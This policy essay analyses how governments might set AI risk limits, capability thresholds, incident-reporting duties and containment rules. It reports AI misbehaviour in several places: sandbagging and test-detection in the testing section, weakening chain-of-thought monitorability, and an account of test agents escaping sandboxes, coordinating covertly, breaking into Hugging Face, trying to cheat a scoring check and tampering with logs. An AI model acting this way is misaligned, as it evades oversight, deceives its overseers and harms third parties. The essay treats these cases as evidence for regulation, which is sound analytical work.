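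A margin of safety helps only if estimates are roughly right, and for AI they differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists in AI risk gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The specialists' estimate is above HSE's limit for members of the public, and even the lower estimate is about 50 times the 1-in-a-million level that many regulators consider acceptable. Both estimates concern AI as a whole, so neither shows that any particular model is too dangerous.

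The history of nuclear power suggests that careful estimates can also be too low. A 1975 US government study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. By the end of 2011, five cores at commercial power plants had melted in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or roughly one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is loose, because the study covered two American designs and four of the five reactors were abroad. But the engineers who did the study understood reactors much better than anyone now understands frontier models.

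When experts disagree this much, the method of combining their estimates can decide the outcome. Suppose three teams estimate the yearly chance that the model with $10 billion in benefits causes a million deaths, and their answers are 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The model passes if the regulator uses the median, which is below the tolerated 1 in 1,400, but fails if it uses the mean, which is about 1 in 300.

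If each team is equally likely to be right, the expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average of their estimates. That loss is about $48 billion, nearly all of it from the most pessimistic team's estimate. One team therefore has a lot of influence over the result, and a regulator should not let an unsupported guess block a product. The regulator could require each team to break its estimate into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, and have different assessors estimate each step. That would show where the teams disagree and which disagreements a test could settle.

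Delay is often worthwhile in such a case. If six months of testing could show which team was right, the delay would cost $5 billion in lost benefits, far less than the expected loss from releasing the model immediately. If no test could settle the question, waiting would only postpone the same decision. When the possible harm is irreversible, the regulator should then probably prefer the risk of blocking a safe model to the risk of allowing a dangerous one.

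Established safety regulators also rely on rules that don't depend on a risk estimate. HSE expects companies to follow recognized good practice whatever their calculations show, and says this controls the risk in most cases. Frontier AI developers have fewer established practices to follow, but some precautions, such as securing model weights, make sense whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

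### What experts and the public would accept

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, a joint project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, again provides the most detailed evidence of what experts think. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and they rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
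| Companies should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| At intermediate levels of risk, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Regulators should base risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
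| Regulators should base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| Regulators should base them on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The experts' preferences resemble the British system more than the FRONTIER test. They wanted an upper limit on risk, with a duty to keep reducing risk even below it, and only moderately supported cost-benefit analysis. They were neutral about a strict rule, mainly because estimates are unreliable, according to the survey. This fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues. They also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44). They strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

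These results show which kinds of rule the experts favor, but not how much risk they would accept, because the survey did not ask for a number. Many participants came from the OECD's own network of AI advisers. The questions also assumed that thresholds were worth having, and some participants objected to this in their comments.

The OECD also held a public consultation, and 45 people responded. Thirteen of them discussed limits based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." Because the respondents were few and self-selected, the consultation is useful for its arguments but cannot show what the public thinks.

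Opinion polls reach more people, but their questions are vaguer. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Taken literally, "proven safe" means no risk at all, a standard that no airliner meets. Pollsters would get more useful answers by describing a model's likely benefits, explaining who would bear the risk, and asking people to choose between odds such as 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 100 million.

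## From a risk limit to a measurable capability

Testers can measure only what a model is able to do, so no test can show directly whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,400 or 1 in 100 million. To enforce a risk limit, a regulator has to link the limit to an ability that can be tested. The regulator starts with the tolerated risk, works out how the harm could happen, identifies the ability that would push the risk over the limit, finds a test for that ability, and decides which safeguard a bad result should trigger. The ability at which safeguards become necessary is called a capability threshold.

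### A cybercrime example with invented numbers

Suppose a government will let a new model add at most $50 million a year to the expected losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The expected annual loss is the number of criminal groups multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the success rate, and the loss per success. The figures here are made up.

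| | Without the model | With the model, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $300 million |

The model adds $200 million, four times the limit. Raising only the success rate would add $60 million, while raising only the number of groups and attempts would add $87.5 million. A regulator that tested only hacking skill would therefore miss the larger effect.

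To set the capability threshold, the regulator first calculates how high the criminals' success rate could rise before losses passed the limit. With the original 2,000 attempts a year, that rate is 7.5%. Cybersecurity experts then judge that a model could raise the rate that far if it could break into 8 of 20 practice networks without help. Because that judgment is uncertain, the regulator leaves a margin and requires safeguards for any model that can break into at least 5 of the 20.

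By the same arithmetic, the safeguards must prevent three-quarters of the added loss, cutting it from $200 million to $50 million. If a rule required only "a filter" at 5 of 20, a developer could comply with one that stopped very little.

These ransomware losses would not count as a catastrophic risk under the July FRONTIER Act, because no single attack does $1 billion of damage. The regulator would use the same method, with smaller numbers, to estimate the risk of an attack on a power grid, but the inputs are much harder to find. If four groups each make one attempt a year and the model raises their success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the yearly chance of a disaster rises from about 0.4% to 2%.

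### How developers word their thresholds

Developers mostly define their own thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

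In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which included isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights, and a pause in internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because it makes uncertainty a reason to act. But OpenAI decided for itself what evidence would have ruled the level out, and the announcement gave no test scores.

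Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and accepts that people may disagree widely about what counts as one.

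Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company reviews a detailed safety argument before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels. It also does this before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

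A court would struggle to apply phrases like "significantly help". Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model had exceeded the limit, and neither would be clearly wrong.

### Risk tiers in the European code

The EU Code of Practice requires a signatory to define capability tiers for each risk, including at least one above the level its model has reached, and to estimate when it expects to reach the next tier. For the ransomware example, a developer might put a model that explains known software flaws in the lowest tier, one that breaks into 5 of 20 practice networks in the next, and one that defeats a well-defended bank's security in the highest. Including an unreached tier means the developer has to plan for a capability before its model has it.

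The developer then writes acceptance criteria, which specify how it will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable with safeguards in place. The safety margin must allow for test errors and for safeguards that might weaken. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must respond, for example by adding safeguards, delaying the release or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risk before going ahead.

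The code leaves both the tiers and the criteria to the developer. The AI Office can compare companies' tiers and question a lax one, which is more supervision than American developers face, but the code sets no common level of acceptable risk.

### Who should set the threshold

California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act also let developers choose their own thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to identify the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. Despite the name, these are capability thresholds. Under both texts, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days but does not need anyone's approval.

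Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and might try to include a minimum threshold. A developer would object that the statute refers to thresholds the developer uses. The developer could also quote the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which calls the rulemaking power "narrow". If Congress wants the Under Secretary to have the power to reject a threshold, it should write that power into the bill.

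The best argument for letting developers choose is their expertise. They have the model, its usage logs and most of the people who know how to test it. Government rules also go out of date quickly. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, Anthropic's best model solved about 20% in February 2025 and about 55% that September. A regulation that took a year to write might have set a threshold that every leading model had passed by the time it took effect. Khan warned in June that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist, and a government threshold would have the same problem.

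A developer loses money when its own model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy shows how competition can affect a voluntary commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but it is also a strong reason for a threshold that binds every developer. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those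 arguments are good enough.

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. From the mid-2000s, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. When regulators later asked several banks to assess the same hypothetical loans, their answers differed noticeably. In 2017 regulators agreed that banks could keep using their models, but that the capital requirement they calculated could not fall below 72.5% of the amount given by a standard formula. An AI regulator has no standard formula, though it could still set a minimum in words.

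Some proposals would give government a larger role. The US Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department use its test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing in a plan for Congress. Testing first makes sense because the government would learn what it can measure before writing binding limits.

The regulator could reasonably describe the dangerous ability and the kind of person a model must not help, and leave developers to propose the tests for its approval. A developer could tighten its threshold at any time but would need permission to loosen it. The rule on permission matters most, because developers are most tempted to loosen a threshold when a valuable new model is about to cross it.

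### What quantitative models have found

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers like those above with estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They used the same four factors as the ransomware example and split each attack into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the full method.

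An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the researchers multiply the chance of each step, given that the previous one worked. Suppose a criminal has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 40% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of locking the files. The whole attack succeeds 10% of the time. If AI makes each step a fifth more likely to work, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time, an increase of nearly three-quarters, and errors in the estimates for each step compound in the same way.

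To connect AI to these figures, the researchers chose hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could complete them. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each estimate, discussed their answers at a workshop, and then answered again. One scenario took about 50 estimates per expert, so to cover all nine scenarios the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

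In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, are hard to believe. The researchers attribute them partly to the AI estimator, which gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so cut off the largest losses.

The human and AI estimators' probabilities for each step were within 6% of each other on average. But the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also had trouble, and one estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline they had been given.

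With a tenfold spread, a regulator could not tell whether a model added $20 million or $200 million to yearly losses, so it could not enforce the $50 million limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The method is still useful because it shows that experts disagree mainly about how many criminals will use AI and how often. Police and insurers could collect data on both.

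The Forecasting Research Institute did a similar exercise for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and DNA orders were screened. These estimates are opinions about an event with almost no track record. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model the institute had tested in 2025 already did. Regulators should therefore write safeguards for a threshold well before experts expect a model to cross it.

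Developers still mostly describe risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models through a series of claims, such as that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". This lets outsiders challenge each claim rather than only a single verdict, but they cannot compare "very unlikely" with a limit of 1 in 100,000.

### What tests can miss

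Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the test result is wrong. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and it takes time, tools and good instructions. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the EU code, developers should match the effort of likely attackers, though they may have to guess how much effort that is.

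A model can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Cheating, by contrast, makes a score overstate how well a model can do the task, though the cheating itself may be evidence of a different danger. In one UK AISI hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. UK AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

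Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may then give the answers their evaluators want. OpenAI reported in December that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on pollution controls. Those controls were mostly off on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. European regulators responded by adding tests on real roads. AI testers can make their environments more realistic and monitor models in ordinary use, but they can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

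Safeguards can fail in use after passing a test. If testers make 300 attempts to get past a filter and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 of every million malicious requests would get through. Attackers also look for weaknesses that the testers didn't check. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute's experts now needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a general way around one model's safety rules. That was progress, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A safeguard that takes experts several hours to bypass may stop an amateur, unless somebody publishes the method.

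Many safeguards, including the monitors OpenAI introduced for Astra, also depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. These safeguards will catch less if a model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or can control what that reasoning shows. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined both abilities and concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In the UK, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

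This affects the threshold as well as the safeguard. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify a release should have to show that the monitoring still works on each new model. If it no longer works, the developer should no longer be able to count it in the risk calculation, even if the new model is no better at hacking than the old one.

### Measuring AI research done by AI

Thresholds for recursive self-improvement are the least settled, because people disagree about what to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time. Research then goes only about 1.8 times as fast, even if AI writes every line of code.

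People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable too. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

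A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a capable research engineer as an assistant, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That is hard to check without an experiment in which some researchers work without the model.

Anthropic measures the result instead. It considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible main cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). This measure reflects how soon a much more dangerous model could arrive, which matters most to a regulator. But faster progress takes months to observe, and more chips or staff could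 also explain it.

Anthropic's definition lets it act on what it expects as well as what it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 9 the company published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company. A regulator that tested only individual models would have missed what the company told investors, which was the more important of the two statements.

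In August 2026, US Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (H.R. 10180) to collect better evidence. It would apply when the federal standards agency, which houses CAISI, agrees to test a frontier model before release. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how much it used AI to build the model, including any figures it already keeps, an estimate of how much of that work no human reviewed, and how it made the estimate. The tests would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own.

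The question about human review is the best part of the bill, because a laboratory's speed doesn't show whether people still check its important decisions. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* points out that the government has no reliable way to track how quickly these internal abilities are growing.

But the bill sets no threshold, so a worrying answer would not trigger any action. It also works only through voluntary agreements on testing before release, so it would not cover a developer that declined to sign one or a model that a company used only internally. Congress could cover both cases by requiring every large developer to report these figures at regular intervals, whether or not it planned a release. The figures would need a common definition of "human review" that excludes approving changes too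 quickly to check them, such as 500 an hour.

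## Incidents that must be reported

Tests can miss what a model will do in practice, so a regulator also has to learn from things that go wrong. If the law requires a report only after a catastrophe, the report will add little to what is already in the news. Reports of near misses, events that did little harm but could easily have done much more, are more useful because they can reveal dangers that no test was designed to find.

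In a well-known example from nuclear power, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in September 1977, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached them. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

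### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from each other. In May some agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software service, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet. The service failed in early July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out of the sandboxes again.

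Many of the OpenAI agents were stuck on a very hard hacking test and looked for answers elsewhere. Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data and staff credentials. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. The company connected its agents to the break-in the next day and told the public on July 21.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the hack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat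 on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, partly by tampering with logs. According to OpenAI, these efforts gained them nothing because its own scoring program did not run the check they were trying to beat.

Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

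### Four kinds of incident

The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 has a similar list but requires physical harm in more cases.

| Incident | July FRONTIER Act | California SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration | Reportable without harm | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI's account mentions none |
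| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable | No; the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable without harm | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Probably under the federal bill, not in California |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | Arguable |

The federal bill would therefore probably have required a report, but it does not define "loss of control". A developer could argue that it kept control because it stopped the agents as soon as it noticed them. That would be a poor reading because it would exempt companies that notice late. Congress could rule it out by covering any model that gets past a barrier meant to confine it.

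A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The break-in posed no such risk, so only the 72-hour deadline would have applied.

If the reporting period began on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company told the public. But courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. If the team that saw agents reach the internet in late May knew enough to trigger the reporting period, the report would have been due around the beginning of June, more than five weeks before the break-in. Early warning of this kind is the main advantage of requiring reports even when no harm has occurred.

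The first report only has to contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, plus anything the Under Secretary requires by regulation. Early reports are often incomplete. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. The bill lets a developer amend its report, but it doesn't require a fuller one later unless the Under Secretary writes a rule to that effect. It also gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or testimony.

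The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which only large developers must send, could fill some of this gap. California requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer that assesses less has less to disclose. The federal bill requires a summary of "an assessment", which a regulator could more plausibly read as a duty to make one. Under the federal bill, a developer also needs the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas the California provision, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state. Under either text, OpenAI would have mentioned the May escapes in a June summary only if it had recognized that they mattered.

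### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. The legislature had raised that threshold in late amendments, which limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

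Only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered it soon after the break-in and found every part of the legal test uncertain. It was not yet clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the investigators' later findings about the logs make deception easier to show. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding OpenAI's whole evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill rather than deception, and their reading fits the law's wording better.

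The hardest condition to show is a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer may not know whether an incident meets it until it has investigated, yet whether it must report depends on the answer. The July FRONTIER Act keeps this condition, but it matters less there because loss of control has its own category. New York and Illinois use California's definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would not have helped even if their laws had been in force.

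### The European definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI told the office about the break-in, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the act may not have required OpenAI to do so.

Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a stolen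 database would not count.

The European Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, including a model copying its own weights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers breaches in which a model was involved. LawAI argues that both texts should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because reporting is meant to inform the regulator of systemic risks. This argument is persuasive, but neither text binds a court.

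It is also unclear which models count, since the act mostly covers those on the EU market. An internal research model did most of the hacking, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act and that an honest report then had to describe the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

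| Law or bill | Was a report required? | Recipient | Deadline, counting from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | Cal OES | 15 days (August 4) |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No; not yet in force, with California's definition | State agencies | 72 hours (July 23) |
| July FRONTIER Act | Not law, but probably yes under its text | Under Secretary for AI Security | 72 hours (July 23) |
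| EU AI Act | Uncertain from the act alone; probably yes on the Commission's reading | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; the code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach (July 25) |

OpenAI's conduct in other cases suggests that the uncertainty matters. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

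### How many near misses to report

LawAI wants California to require reports of specific events whether or not they cause harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. A developer can usually tell whether such an event has happened, which is easier than judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. LawAI would also require reports on near misses and anything else the developer considers important to public safety. This last category depends on the developer's judgment, so it might not have covered the May escapes, but a rule about getting around controls would have.

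The opposing worry is that a broad definition would bring the regulator more reports than it can handle. Cal OES told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Penalties can also encourage too much reporting. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, partly because a bank can be penalized for missing a suspicious customer but not for reporting an innocent one. The July FRONTIER Act likewise penalizes failing to report but not reporting too much.

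There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, however. If five companies each reported 80 incidents a year, the regulator would receive about eight reports a week, which even a small office could read. Eighty is close to the number of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. But the total depends on what counts as one incident. If every agent that left its sandbox counted separately, the July events alone could produce more than a thousand reports. A rule should therefore let a developer combine related events in one report.

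Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce the burden. A developer could send a brief notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the problem, and less urgent events could wait for a periodic report. They would allow more time even for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. That seems too lenient when a model has attacked another company, because the victim may still be trying to identify the attacker. An escape that the developer quickly contained could reasonably wait for the next quarterly report.

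SB 53 also provides a way to avoid duplicate reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may recognize federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, even if those rules don't require a report to the state.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Under the July bill, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns what happened, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on the tests that led to the break-in, and says its current ones would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. It also suggests shielding developers from sanctions if they report promptly, as aviation does. An American pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential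 NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, and the program receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Protection for AI developers should not cover recklessness, such as continuing to run tests they know are unsafe.

### The first year of SB 53

No official figures exist yet. The first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's list of required reports (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary will be anonymized, so the public may learn little from it about any one company.

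The known incidents suggest that the law has missed the most important ones. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes soon after OpenAI did, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A summary listing no incidents would therefore be weak evidence that none occurred. A fall in the number of listed incidents in later years would also be hard to interpret, because models might have become safer or better at avoiding detection.

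California is already reconsidering the law. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law (Governor of California, 2026, *What they are saying*). In the same release, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praises the proposals but cautions that much depends on how the statute is worded.

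Someone also has to investigate the reported incidents. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and warn other developers with the same weakness. That last step is the one that failed after Davis-Besse. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a November proposal for a permanent federal investigator. An earlier body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies.

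### Adding a duty to contain models

Incident reporting does little to prevent a first incident, though it helps prevent later ones. The containment language that Representative Subramanyam proposed for the FRONTIER Act could do more to prevent the first, and he wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September, Kelley reported. The bill's July text requires large developers to describe how they protect model weights from theft but has no specific requirement to keep a model under test from reaching other people's computers.

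In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. A rule that required only a tested sandbox would therefore have changed little. A better containment rule would assume that barriers sometimes fail, and require developers to watch for escapes and stop the activity quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Congress could make a similar time limit the legal minimum and let developers choose how to monitor, since methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones.

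A containment duty would also make incident reports more useful. Under the July bill, a developer could report an escape on time and restart the same test the next day without breaking any specific rule, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. If the law required containment, the report would be evidence of whether the developer had met that duty. This could make developers more reluctant to report, so the penalty for hiding an escape should be larger than the penalty for the escape.

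## Powers to halt or license a model

A report of an escape or a bad test result helps only if someone can act on it. Legislators have proposed two main ways for the government to stop a dangerous model. Under a halt power, a developer may train and release a model unless the regulator shows that it is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer may not release the model until it shows that the model is safe. American law already uses both approaches. A carmaker can sell a new car without government approval, though the government can order a recall later, whereas a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug.

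### When the evidence is weak

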